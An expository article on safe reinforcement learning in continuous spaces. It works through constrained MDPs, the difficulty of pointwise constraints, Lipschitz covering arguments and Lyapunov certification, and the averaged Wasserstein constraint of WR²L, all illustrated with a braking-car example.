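# Constraint formulations for safe reinforcement learning in continuous state and action spaces

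## What can be constrained in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers apply it to robots, vehicles, power grids and medical treatment, where a bad action can do lasting damage. Reward alone does not prevent such actions. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, which may earn a high reward by driving fast and so become more likely to hit something. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds constraints to the search for reward. These can limit what the agent does or the model of the world that it trains against.

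### The Markov decision process

A car is driving towards a wall and has to stop in front of it. Ten times a second, a controller reads the distance to the wall, x, and the speed, v, and sets the brake pedal to a position a, from 0 (released) to 1 (fully pressed). The pair s = (x, v) is the *state*, a is the *action*, and (s, a) is a *state-action pair*.

The *transition model* P(s′ | s, a) is the distribution of the next state given the current state and action. For the car, elementary mechanics supplies it. If b is the deceleration at full pedal, in metres per second squared, then a tenth of a second later

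v′ = v − 0.1·b·a  and  x′ = x − 0.1·v + 0.005·b·a,

until the car stops or reaches the wall. Here all the probability sits on a single next state; gusts of wind or patches of ice would spread it out. Suppose the manufacturer gives b = 8. Wear, load and road surface all change that figure, so nobody knows the brake strength of a particular car exactly.

The *reward* r(s, a) is a number that scores one step. Let it be the metres covered in that step, so that the car does well by getting close to the wall quickly. A *policy* π is the rule that gives the agent's action, or a distribution over actions, in each state. The *return* of a policy is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

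J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and E averages over whatever is random in the start, the actions and the transitions. States, actions, transition model, reward and discount factor together make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at each step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about 2 seconds. The car will use γ = 0.99, which gives a horizon of about 10 seconds.

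### States and actions that are real numbers

When there are only a few possible states and actions, a program can store rewards, transition probabilities and the policy in lookup tables with an entry for every state-action pair. Distance, speed and pedal position are real numbers, so no table can list all their values. A designer can approximate them with a grid, but the grid leaves out the states and actions between its points, as Lee (2026) observes in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, and so may exclude useful motions.

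In continuous spaces, sums over states and actions become integrals, and a random policy assigns each action a probability density, or probability per unit of action space, instead of a probability. If the action is a pedal position, for example, any exact position has probability zero, and the probability of a range of positions is the integral of the density over that range.

The agent uses a neural network instead of a table. Lee describes a method for actions with upper and lower limits, in which the network takes in the state and returns the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. The program draws a number z from this distribution and maps it to the permitted range. For the pedal, this gives a = 0.5 + 0.5·tanh z, which always lies between 0 and 1. If the network returns μ = 2 and σ = 1 in some state, the median pedal position is 0.98, but in about 2.3% of draws z falls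 below zero and the pedal goes less than halfway down. This randomness lets the agent try different actions while it learns, but Lee stresses that it does not guarantee safety.

### Where a policy spends its time

Many constraints are averages, and an average needs a distribution to be taken over. The usual choice is the *discounted visitation distribution* of the policy. For any set B of state-action pairs,

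ν(B) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr( (sₜ, aₜ) is in B ).

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one. On Murphy's reading of the discount factor, ν describes the pair at which a run breaks off if it has a chance of 1 − γ of ending after each step. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use the same distribution to rewrite the return of a policy as a plain average:

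J(π) = E[ r(s, a) ] / (1 − γ), with (s, a) drawn from ν.

ν depends on the policy because different policies visit different state-action pairs. Its weight can also fall on unexpected pairs. If the car starts 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second and immediately brakes fully with b = 8, it stops after 25 steps and then stands still. At γ = 0.99, the braking steps carry 22% of the weight of ν and the stationary steps carry 78%, so an average over ν mostly reflects the car after it has stopped.

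### The constrained Markov decision process

To express safety, the designer adds a *cost* c(s, a), a number separate from the reward that measures how unsafe a state or action is. For the car, let the cost be 1 on the step in which it hits the wall and 0 on every other step. The *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999, then poses this problem:

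maximise J(π) subject to C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

C(π) is the expected cumulative cost, and d is the most the designer will accept. Like the return, C(π) equals an average over ν divided by 1 − γ, in this case the average cost. With γ = 0.99, a limit of d = 0.1 therefore limits the average cost per step to 0.001. Kushwaha and colleagues leave out the division when they write the problem in terms of visitation, so their limit in that form applies directly to the average cost per step. If failure has a cost of 1, C(π) is roughly the probability of failure, discounted more the later the failure occurs.

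Three simple policies show the problem at work, all starting from 30 metres and 20 metres per second.

| Policy | Return, b = 8 | Cumulative cost, b = 8 | Cumulative cost, b = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never brake | 28.0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Brake fully after 0.2 seconds | 26.7 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Brake fully at once | 23.1 | 0 | 0 |

Of the three options, driving into the wall has the highest reward. With the limit d = 0.1, and if the brakes match the manufacturer's figure, the best option is to wait 0.2 seconds and then brake, which stops the car one metre from the wall.

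Most algorithms find such a solution using a *Lagrange multiplier*, a number λ ≥ 0 that sets the weight of the cost in the objective. The agent maximises J(π) − λ(C(π) − d) with no separate constraint, while the algorithm raises λ when the cost exceeds d and lowers it when the cost falls below d. In the table, late braking scores higher than no braking on this objective when λ is above about 1.5.

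The last column of the table shows that if the brakes deliver 7 instead of 8, the car that waits 0.2 seconds hits the wall at 6 metres per second. Only the transition model has changed, while the policy and the definition of cost are the same.

### Limits on behaviour and limits on the model

A CMDP limits the total cost, but a stricter constraint limits the cost of each step. It requires c(s, a) ≤ w, for some threshold w, at every step of every run, so low costs at earlier steps cannot offset a later violation. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state this as a requirement that the inequality hold with probability one at each time step. Kushwaha and colleagues list cases that call for such a constraint, including a minimum distance between vehicles and a limit on the torque of a robot's motors, where exceeding the limit once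 can ruin the hardware. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only above a stable surface.

Recent work on control uses the same strict form, often constraining only the state. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) requires the state to stay inside a safe set at all times. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) measures danger with a function h(s), which has one component for each hazard, such as an obstacle, and treats a state as safe when h(s) ≤ 0. For the car, either condition means keeping the distance to the wall above zero. With a limit at each step, it also matters which states still allow the car to avoid a violation, since at 20 metres per second and 20 metres from the wall, even full braking cannot stop it in time.

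All these constraints restrict the policy and treat the transition model as fixed, whereas the other kind restricts the transition model itself. In *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019) note that engineers usually train a driving policy in a simulator, and that no simulator captures a large city exactly. They therefore look for the policy that does best under the worst transition model in some set. The set must be limited, because if it included a car with b = 0, whose brakes do nothing, no policy could stop the car and the agent would learn nothing from training.

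Abdullah and colleagues draw the boundary around *reference dynamics* P₀, in their case the simulator with its original settings. They admit a model P only if

D( P(· | s, a), P₀(· | s, a) ) ≤ ε for all (s, a).

D measures how far apart the two predictions of the next state are. They use the squared Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. When each model predicts a single next state, as for the car, this is the squared distance between the two predictions. If P₀ is the car with b = 8, then at full pedal a car with b = 7 ends the step 0.1 metres per second faster and half a centimetre closer to the wall. The squared distance is about 0.01 if one counts a metre and a metre per second as equal units. With the pedal released, the two cars behave identically and the distance is zero. The models differ most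 at full pedal, so ε = 0.01 allows brake strengths from roughly 7 to 9.

Both kinds of limit fit one template:

g(s, a) ≤ 0 for all (s, a).

For a limit on the model, g(s, a) is D( P(· | s, a), P₀(· | s, a) ) − ε. For a limit on behaviour, g(s, a) is c(s, a) − w at every state-action pair the policy can reach and zero at all others. In a continuous space, either limit imposes infinitely many constraints, one for each pair.

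The two limits share a template, but lowering w makes the agent more careful by ruling out policies, while lowering ε makes it less careful by ruling out bad worlds it would otherwise prepare for. With ε = 0, the only admissible car has b = 8, and waiting 0.2 seconds is safe. With ε = 0.01, the worst admissible car has b close to 7, and immediate braking is the only policy in the table that avoids the wall. Kushwaha and colleagues accordingly distinguish robust reinforcement learning, which deals with uncertainty about the model, from safe reinforcement learning, which deals with explicit constraints, though the two share techniques such as optimising against a worst case.

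Approximating a cost limit too weakly therefore permits unsafe behaviour. With a model limit, the same error makes the agent give up reward to protect against implausible environments.

### Safety during training and safety afterwards

Learning produces a sequence of policies, π₁, π₂, …, πₙ, and a constraint may apply to all of them or only to the last. Zhao and colleagues call the weaker requirement *safety after convergence*, where the final policy must satisfy the constraint but earlier ones may violate it. *Safety during training* requires every policy in the sequence to satisfy it.

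Methods that aim only for a safe final policy typically penalise violations and leave the agent free to explore. This makes learning efficient, but the final policy may still be unsafe. Methods that aim for safety throughout training either confine the agent to behaviour that prior knowledge of the system shows to be safe, or start from a safe policy and allow a wider range of behaviour as evidence accumulates. Zhao and colleagues judge both of these approaches more conservative because the agent explores less.

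*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) describes an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a new product and could injure the people working beside it long before it has finished learning. The paper's algorithm aims to make each successive policy nearly satisfy the constraints of a CMDP, and it bounds how far a single update can exceed them. The bound applies to expected cumulative cost, so it does not guarantee that every movement of the arm is safe.

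Whether to constrain every policy or only the final one depends on where the car learns. On a test track, any experiment with the pedal can cause a crash, so the early policies matter as much as the last. In a simulator, a crash harms nobody and only the final policy has to be safe, but its safety then depends on how accurately the simulator models the brakes. A policy that waits 0.2 seconds can pass every simulated trial at b = 8 and still hit the wall in a real car with worn brakes.

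## Why can a constraint not be imposed at every state-action pair of a continuous space?

A program cannot check g(s, a) ≤ 0 separately at every state-action pair of a continuous space, because there are infinitely many pairs. Sometimes checking the worst pair is enough. For example, under the limit on the car's model, a moving car with brake strength b ends a step at a squared distance of about 0.01·(b − 8)²·a² from the reference, whatever its position and speed. This distance is largest at full pedal, so the constraint there implies all the others. However, the worst pair is usually not known in advance when the policy is a neural network or the model is a physics simulator.

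### Finitely many parameters, infinitely many constraints

A policy network has a finite vector θ of adjustable parameters, and training can change nothing else. A limit at every state-action pair therefore leads to a *semi-infinite programme*, an optimisation problem of the form

maximise J(θ) subject to g(θ, y) ≤ 0 for all y in Y,

where θ has finitely many components and Y is an infinite set, such as an interval or a region of space. Here y is the pair (s, a). If the limit applies to the model, the parameters of the transition model, such as b, appear in the constraint instead of those of the policy.

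Standard solvers need a finite list of constraints. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2023) note in *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that no all-purpose solver exists even when J and g are linear in the unknowns. A practical method has to replace Y with something finite, such as a grid, a random sample or a search for the worst pair.

### Grids and random samples

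The car's state-action space has three dimensions: distance, speed and pedal position. Ten points along each dimension give 1,000 constraints, which a computer can check instantly. Hopper, a common benchmark that simulates a one-legged robot, has 11 state variables and 3 action variables, so the same spacing gives 10¹⁴ constraints. At a million checks per second, checking them all once would take about three years, and training would need to repeat this after every update. Halving the spacing would multiply the number of constraints by 2¹⁴, or about 16,000.

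A limit on behaviour takes somewhat less computation to check. Once the policy is fixed and deterministic, the state determines the action, so only the 11 state variables need a grid. That grid has 10¹¹ points, which take about 28 hours to check. A limit on the model still needs a grid over both states and actions if it must hold for every action.

Random sampling avoids this growth in the number of points but can miss a violation. Suppose g is positive only in a region with probability 10⁻⁴ under the sampling distribution. The chance that 10,000 independent samples all miss the region is (1 − 10⁻⁴)^10,000, or about 0.37. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 46,000 samples. Such small regions are common in high dimensions. A box that spans a tenth of every axis fills a thousandth of the car's space but only 10⁻¹⁴ of Hopper's.

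The effect appears well below 14 dimensions. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for the cartpole, a cart that balances a pole and has four state variables. The starting states from which they found the controller succeeds filled less than 1% of the training domain, so nearly all uniform samples fell outside this set. Steering the samples towards informative states helped training. They still needed a separate verification step, because success on random samples does not show that a condition holds throughout a continuous domain.

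### Searching for the worst pair

One can also write all the constraints as a single one:

G(θ) = max g(θ, y) over all y in Y, with G(θ) ≤ 0.

This is equivalent to the original, but G is harder to handle than g because it can have kinks even when g is smooth. If g(θ, y) = θy and y ranges from −1 to 1, then G(θ) = |θ|. The worst y jumps from −1 to 1 as θ passes through zero, and so does the slope of G. A training method that follows the gradient at the current worst point can then alternate between two constraints, fixing one while violating the other.

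Finding the worst point is also hard. When g contains a neural network, its surface over Y usually has many peaks, and a hill-climbing search may stop on a low one. The search then gives only a lower bound on G(θ), but a guarantee needs an upper bound. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, studied a basic version of this problem for ReLU networks, which compute piecewise linear functions. They proved that deciding whether a network's output is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else in a given region is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample is enough to show that the property fails and is quick to check, but no known algorithm can always prove in polynomial time that no counterexample exists.

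### A multiplier for every state

The Lagrange multiplier of a CMDP is one number because a CMDP has one constraint on total cost. With a constraint at each state, the penalised objective becomes

J(π) − ∫ λ(s)·g(s, π(s)) ds,

and the multiplier is now a function λ(s) ≥ 0. In a continuous space, the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a separately stored multiplier would receive one update and then stay unused. Some algorithms therefore train a second neural network to supply λ(s).

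Using the same λ at every state changes the problem, because the penalty depends only on the sum of g over the states. A value of −0.5 at one state therefore more than offsets a violation of 0.3 at another. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, accept this during training by applying a single multiplier, fixed at 1, to every state of a grid. They then check the trained policy at each grid state separately, and the guarantee depends on that check.

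### States with no safe action

A pointwise constraint can also be impossible to satisfy. From some starting states, the car cannot stop before it hits the wall, so no policy can avoid the wall from every starting state. An algorithm that raises the Lagrange multiplier λ at the states where the constraint cannot be met will raise it forever.

The form of the cost function can also make a zero-cost constraint impossible to satisfy. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) infers forbidden state-action pairs from an expert's behaviour. Its network gives each pair a score strictly between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed), and the cost falls as the score rises. Since the score never reaches 1, every pair has some cost, and no policy could meet a limit of exactly zero. The method therefore uses a very small positive limit on the expected cost.

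Limits on the model escape this difficulty, since the reference dynamics are at distance zero from themselves and always belong to the model set.

### How smoothness turns a finite check into a guarantee

Checking a function g at finitely many points can cover a continuous space if g cannot change too quickly between them. The function is *L-Lipschitz* if |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for all x and y, so its slope never exceeds L. A *δ-cover* of a region is a finite set of points such that every point in the region is within δ of at least one of them.

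Suppose that g ≤ −Lδ at every point of a δ-cover. Any x in the region has a cover point y within δ, so

g(x) ≤ g(y) + L·‖x − y‖ ≤ −Lδ + Lδ = 0.

The constraint then holds everywhere, but the margin Lδ can make the check reject an admissible model or policy.

With the reference at b = 8 and ε = 0.01 as before, a car with b = 7.1 has a squared distance from the reference of about 0.0081a². For pedal positions from 0 to 1, this never exceeds 0.01, so the car belongs to the model set. The slope over that range is at most 0.0162. A cover with the single point a = 0.5 has δ = 0.5. The squared distance there is 0.0020 and the margin is 0.0081, so their sum is slightly more than 0.01 and the check fails. Using two points, at 0.25 and 0.75, halves the margin to 0.0041. The larger of the two squared distances is 0.0046, and its sum with the margin is below 0.01, so two evaluations are enough to show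 that the constraint holds at all of the infinitely many pedal positions.

The covering argument works only if the cost has a finite Lipschitz constant L. The car's crash cost doesn't have one, because it jumps from 0 to 1. A designer who wants to use a cover should instead constrain a continuous quantity, such as the distance to the wall.

Even with smoothness, the number of cover points needed grows rapidly with dimension. Each point covers a ball of radius δ and volume Vₙδⁿ, where Vₙ is the volume of the unit ball in n dimensions. A region of volume 1 therefore needs at least 1/(Vₙδⁿ) points. For δ = 0.1, the minimum is 5 points in one dimension, about 240 in three and about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ in fourteen.

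### A pendulum on a grid

Berkenkamp and colleagues put the covering argument to work on a system whose dynamics are partly unknown. Their constraint uses a *Lyapunov function* v, which is zero at the goal state and positive everywhere else, much like the energy of a pendulum that comes to rest. If every step lowers v throughout the set of states where v ≤ c, then the system never leaves that set and eventually reaches the goal. The pointwise constraint is

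v(next state) < v(current state)

at every state in the set other than the goal, and Berkenkamp and colleagues call a direct check on the continuous domain intractable without further restrictive assumptions.

They lay a grid over the states so that each state lies within τ of a grid point, and require v to fall by more than a margin at the grid points. The margin follows from three Lipschitz constants: L_v for the Lyapunov function, L_f for the dynamics and L_π for the policy. Moving the state by τ changes v at the current state by at most L_v·τ. It also changes the action by up to L_π·τ, and so the next state by up to L_f·(1 + L_π)·τ. The margin is therefore

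(L_v·L_f·(1 + L_π) + L_v)·τ.

A policy that reacts sharply to small changes in the state has a large L_π and needs a finer grid. To allow for the unknown part of the dynamics, the method fits a statistical model to measurements and uses a high-probability upper bound on v at the next state. If the condition holds at every grid point in the set, the guarantee holds on the whole set with the chosen probability.

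The test system was a simulated inverted pendulum with two state variables, angle and angular velocity. Its motor is too weak to recover from large angles, so the method does not impose the constraint on all states. It looks for the largest c for which the check succeeds and gathers data only inside the resulting set. The initial model used too low a mass and left out friction. After 50 measurements, the certified set had grown and still lay inside the true safe region. The pendulum never fell during learning.

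The experiment gives a weaker guarantee than the theorem. The theoretical confidence intervals were so wide that Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced them with narrower ones, which hold with high probability for each state separately but not for every state at once. They also say that the dimension of the grid is the main obstacle to handling larger systems, and suggest using a finer grid only where necessary.

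### Constraints indexed by a continuous parameter

A solver can also build its list of constraints as it goes. Zhang and colleagues do this for *semi-infinitely constrained MDPs*, in which there is one limit on expected cumulative cost for every value of a continuous parameter y:

maximise J(π) subject to C_y(π) ≤ u_y for all y in Y.

One example is a ship that must reach port quickly while keeping the total pollution at every location y below a threshold u_y. Here y is a place on the map, not a state of the ship. Each constraint still bounds an average over whole voyages, but there are infinitely many constraints, one for each location.

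When there are finitely many states and actions and the transition model is known, the problem is a linear semi-infinite programme in the visitation distribution, which Zhang and colleagues solve with an *exchange method*. The method solves the problem for a short list of constraints, finds the y whose constraint the solution violates most, adds that constraint to the list, and repeats until the worst violation is below a tolerance η.

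Smoothness in y guarantees that the process stops. If the violation changes by at most β per unit of y, then once the constraint at some y is on the list, the violation stays below the tolerance η at all points within η/β of that y. Each new y must therefore be more than η/β away from all earlier ones, and only finitely many such points fit into a bounded set. Their number can grow exponentially with the dimension of Y, so the worst-case bound is no better than that of a fixed grid.

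On a sewage discharge problem where Y is a square, nine constraints selected by the method left much smaller violations than nine grid points. A second algorithm, which handles neural network policies, needs no multipliers. If the worst violation is within the tolerance, it takes a step that raises the reward. Otherwise, it takes a step that reduces that violation. On the ship problem, it found a short route within the limits, while training with a fixed grid of 1,000 constraints failed to find a feasible route. Y has two dimensions in both problems, whereas an index over Hopper's state-action pairs would have fourteen.

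### Certifying neural controllers

Work on verification has extended pointwise checks beyond two dimensions. These methods usually check a Lyapunov condition, which must hold at every state in a region for a system controlled by a neural network. Many of them use the exchange method with a network in place of the linear programme. They train on a finite set of states, search for counterexamples, add these to the training set and repeat.

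*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses a *branch and bound* search. The program divides the region into boxes and computes a bound on g for each one. It discards the boxes where the bound proves that the constraint holds and splits the others in two, so the grid becomes fine only where the constraint is nearly violated. With a Lipschitz constant K and a tolerance η, the number of boxes can still grow like (K/η)ⁿ. For functions with a bound H on their second derivatives, the growth is like (H/η)^(n/2). If both ratios are 100 and n = 8, the count falls from about 10¹⁶ to about 10⁸, leaving aside constant factors.

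The time to check the decrease of the Lyapunov function on a graphics processor nevertheless rises steeply. These figures are for the smallest networks that Wei and colleagues tested:

| System | State variables | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 seconds |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1.3 seconds |
| Cartpole | 4 | 13 seconds |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 8.4 minutes |
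| SCARA robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours |

Their certificates also remain valid despite errors in the model, provided the error at every state is within a known bound. Their work does not show how to obtain such a bound.

Yarbrough and colleagues use a piecewise linear Lyapunov function. Its slope is constant within each piece, so only the dynamics remain nonlinear, and positivity needs to be checked only at the corners. Their program certified a pendulum with a neural controller in 11 seconds and a two-jointed robot arm with four state variables in 53 minutes. It handled up to ten state variables, on an epidemic model that has no controller.

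Other recent results lie in the same range. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a certificate for a system with three state variables, in which a magnet levitates an iron ball. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a quadrotor benchmark in which a small network approximates the dynamics, so a certificate covers the approximation and not the aircraft. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes exact verification as difficult to scale to large state spaces and deep networks, and uses looser bounds that require less computation.

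The largest of these systems with a neural controller has eight state variables, fewer than Hopper's eleven. A limit on the model would also add Hopper's three action variables to the search.

### What an average says about the peak

When g cannot be checked at every point, the common substitute is to limit its average. Abdullah and colleagues do this to make their limit on the model usable. A small average still permits large values in small regions. If g is smooth, however, a high peak must have a wide base, which raises the average.

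Let g be non-negative and L-Lipschitz in n dimensions. It could be the distance between two models, or the amount of a violation with zero where there is none. Suppose that g reaches a peak of height h at some point x*. At a distance r from x*, its value is at least h − Lr, so g lies above a cone of height h whose base is a ball of radius h/L. If this ball lies inside the domain and the weighting distribution has density at least ρ throughout it, then the average of g is at least ρ times the volume under the cone:

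average ≥ ρ·Vₙ·hⁿ⁺¹ / ((n + 1)·Lⁿ).

Solving for h turns a limit on the average into a cap on the peak:

h ≤ ( (n + 1)·Lⁿ·average / (ρ·Vₙ) )^(1/(n+1)).

With L = ρ = 1, the cap depends on the dimension as follows.

| Dimensions | Cap on the peak if the average is 10⁻⁴ | Average needed for a cap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 (the car) | 0.10 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 14 (Hopper) | 0.67 | 4 × 10⁻³² |

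In one dimension, a bound on the average usefully limits the worst case. In fourteen dimensions, the exponent is 1/15, so a tenfold reduction of the average lowers the cap by only 14%. A ball of volume 1 in fourteen dimensions has a radius of 1.04, so a function with L = 1 that is zero at the ball's edge cannot exceed 1.04, whatever its average. The average of 10⁻⁴ lowers that limit by about a third. No sharper general bound exists under these assumptions, because the cone satisfies them and attains the bound when the density is uniform.

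The cap also depends on ρ, which cannot exceed 1 everywhere on a domain of volume 1 and is often far smaller. Some visitation distributions ν have no density. For the car that brakes fully at once, ν puts all its weight on 26 state-action pairs. Between those pairs ρ is zero, so the bound does not cap the peak.

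## How does an averaged constraint keep a simulator's dynamics close to a reference?

Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning (WR²L), an algorithm by Abdullah and colleagues, is an early, clear example of an averaged constraint on a model. It trains a policy in a simulator while a second optimisation changes the simulator's physical parameters to make the policy perform badly. The constraint limits how far, on average, the changed dynamics can be from the reference dynamics.

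### The cost of moving probability

Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare the Wasserstein distance between two distributions to the work of reshaping one pile of sand into another. A plan for the move is a joint distribution κ(x, y), which gives the amount of probability that goes from x to y. Summed over y it must reproduce the first distribution, μ, and summed over x it must reproduce the second, ν. The distance of order p is the cost of the cheapest plan:

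W_p(μ, ν) = ( min over κ of ∫ d(x, y)ᵖ dκ(x, y) )^(1/p),

where d(x, y) is the distance between two states. Abdullah and colleagues use the square of W₂, so moving some probability costs its amount times the squared distance.

When the car is travelling at 20 metres per second with the brake pedal fully down, the reference, with b = 8, predicts a speed of 19.2 after one step. A model with b = 7 always predicts 19.3. Another model uses b = 8, but on a random one in 64 steps the brakes do nothing and the speed stays at 20. Both models have a squared distance of about 0.01 from the reference, since 1 × 0.1² and (1/64) × 0.8² are equal. Abdullah and colleagues chose the distance partly for this property. A designer can accept a model with a small constant bias, or one that is occasionally very wrong, but a model that is often very wrong is useless.

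A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same next state. If the reference predicts a single next state, as it does for the car, every other model has an infinite KL divergence from it. The Wasserstein distance stays finite and still shows which of two models is closer to the reference, but the designer has to choose units, for example by deciding how many metres of error are as bad as an error of one metre per second.

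### From every pair to an average

Let θ be the parameters of the policy, φ the parameters of the simulator, such as masses and friction coefficients, and J(θ, φ) the return of the policy in that simulator. The objective is

max over θ of min over φ of J(θ, φ).

With φ₀ for the reference parameters, the pointwise model set contains every φ for which W₂²( P_φ(· | s, a), P₀(· | s, a) ) ≤ ε for all (s, a). Abdullah and colleagues replace these infinitely many constraints with a single one on the average:

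W(φ) = E[ W₂²( P_φ(· | s, a), P₀(· | s, a) ) ] ≤ ε.

To sample from the weighting distribution, the method runs the reference simulator with actions chosen uniformly at random, pools all the resulting state-action pairs, and draws from that pool. Because the policy being trained doesn't affect the pool, the program can compute the shape of the model set once, before training starts.

For the car, this means random pedal positions. Starting 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, the car then almost always hits the wall before it stops, so nearly every pair in the pool has a moving car. The squared distance at a pair is about 0.01·(b − 8)²·a², and the average of a² over uniform pedal positions is 1/3. Hence

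W(b) = 0.01·(b − 8)² / 3.

With ε = 0.01, the averaged constraint allows brake strengths from 6.3 to 9.7, while the pointwise constraint allows 7 to 9. A car with b = 6.3 needs almost 32 metres to stop, so it hits the wall even if it brakes fully at once, and the agent would be preparing for a crash that no policy can prevent. Lowering ε to 0.0033 narrows the averaged constraint's range to 7 to 9. A value of ε that suits one form of the constraint can therefore be wrong for the other.

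### From the average to an ellipsoid

Computing W(φ) for every candidate φ would take many simulator runs. WR²L instead uses a second-order Taylor expansion around the reference parameters:

W(φ) ≈ W(φ₀) + ∇W(φ₀)ᵀ(φ − φ₀) + ½(φ − φ₀)ᵀH₀(φ − φ₀).

H₀ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of W at φ₀. The first term is zero because the reference is at distance zero from itself. The second is zero because W is never negative, which makes φ₀ a minimum, and the gradient vanishes at a minimum. The constraint becomes

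½(φ − φ₀)ᵀH₀(φ − φ₀) ≤ ε.

The parameters that satisfy the constraint form an ellipsoid centred on the reference. The ellipsoid extends further in directions where changing the parameters has less effect on the predictions.

The return also depends on φ in a complicated way, so WR²L approximates it by a straight line. If g is the gradient of the return with respect to the simulator's parameters, the worst φ is the one that makes gᵀ(φ − φ₀) as small as possible within the ellipsoid. With a Lagrange multiplier λ on the constraint, the derivative is zero when

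g + λH₀(φ − φ₀) = 0, so φ − φ₀ = −(1/λ)·H₀⁻¹g.

A linear function takes its minimum on the boundary of the ellipsoid. Putting this φ into the constraint as an equality gives λ² = gᵀH₀⁻¹g / (2ε), and therefore

φ* = φ₀ − √( 2ε / (gᵀH₀⁻¹g) ) · H₀⁻¹g.

Suppose there are two parameters, with H₀ = diag(4, 1), ε = 0.5 and g = (2, 1). Then H₀⁻¹g = (0.5, 1) and gᵀH₀⁻¹g = 2. The scaling factor √(2ε / gᵀH₀⁻¹g) is 0.707, so the step away from the reference is −(0.354, 0.707). This step lies on the constraint boundary, since ½(4 × 0.354² + 0.707²) = 0.5.

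The return is twice as sensitive to the first parameter, but the step changes the second one more because an equal change in the first uses up four times as much of the limit. According to the linear approximation, the step lowers the return by 1.41, compared with 1.21 for moving straight down the gradient to the boundary.

### Estimating the derivatives from simulator runs

The formula needs g and H₀, but many physics simulators return only the next state and the reward, without derivatives. Abdullah and colleagues estimate both by trial. They add a random vector ξ to the parameters, with each component drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, run the simulator and average the results:

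g ≈ (1/σ²)·E[ ξ·J(θ, φ + ξ) ].

This works because J(θ, φ + ξ) is roughly J(θ, φ) + ξᵀg. Multiplied by ξ, the first term averages to zero because ξ does, and the second averages to σ²g.

However, it averages to zero only over many runs. Suppose there is one parameter, with a return of about 1,000, g = 3 and σ = 0.1. A perturbation of +0.1 then gives an estimate of 10,003, and a perturbation of −0.1 gives −9,997. Their mean is 3, which is correct, but each estimate is off by 10,000 and so is useless on its own.

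The Hessian has a similar formula:

H₀ ≈ (1/σ⁴)·E[ W(φ₀ + ξ)·(ξξᵀ − σ²I) ],

where I is the identity matrix. With one parameter and W = ½Hξ², the two parts come to 1.5H and 0.5H, and their difference is H. To measure W itself, the program starts the reference simulator and the altered one from the same state-action pair and compares the next states. For 21 parameters, H₀ has 231 distinct entries, but the program has to estimate them only once.

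Training then alternates between the simulator and the policy. With the policy fixed, the program computes φ*, moves the simulator's parameters part of the way towards it, estimates g again at the new point and repeats. The parameters stay inside the ellipsoid because it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The program then fixes the simulator and improves the policy with an ordinary learning algorithm. Abdullah and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that discourages large changes to the policy in a single update.

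The search for bad parameters relies on local gradients, so if the return has several local minima within the ellipsoid, the search may stop at one that is not the lowest. The policy then trains against a simulator that is milder than the worst one allowed.

### Why the simulator's own parameters

φ could be the weights of a neural network that predicts the next state, and Abdullah and colleagues tried this first. The networks fitted the training data but broke the laws of mechanics. In the cartpole task, for instance, the pole's angle changed although its angular velocity did not. The problem was worse for robots with more joints. Abdullah and colleagues therefore kept the simulator's equations and changed only physical quantities such as densities, damping and friction, so that every candidate model obeys the laws of mechanics.

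### The experiments

The tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies. Besides PPO, the comparison included three other algorithms:

- Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) puts an explicit limit on how far each update can change the policy.
- Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains a second agent that pushes the robot to make it fail.
- The probabilistic action robust method (PR-MDP) sometimes replaces the agent's action with a harmful one.

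Each test return was the mean of 20 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, in a simulator with parameters that differed from the reference.

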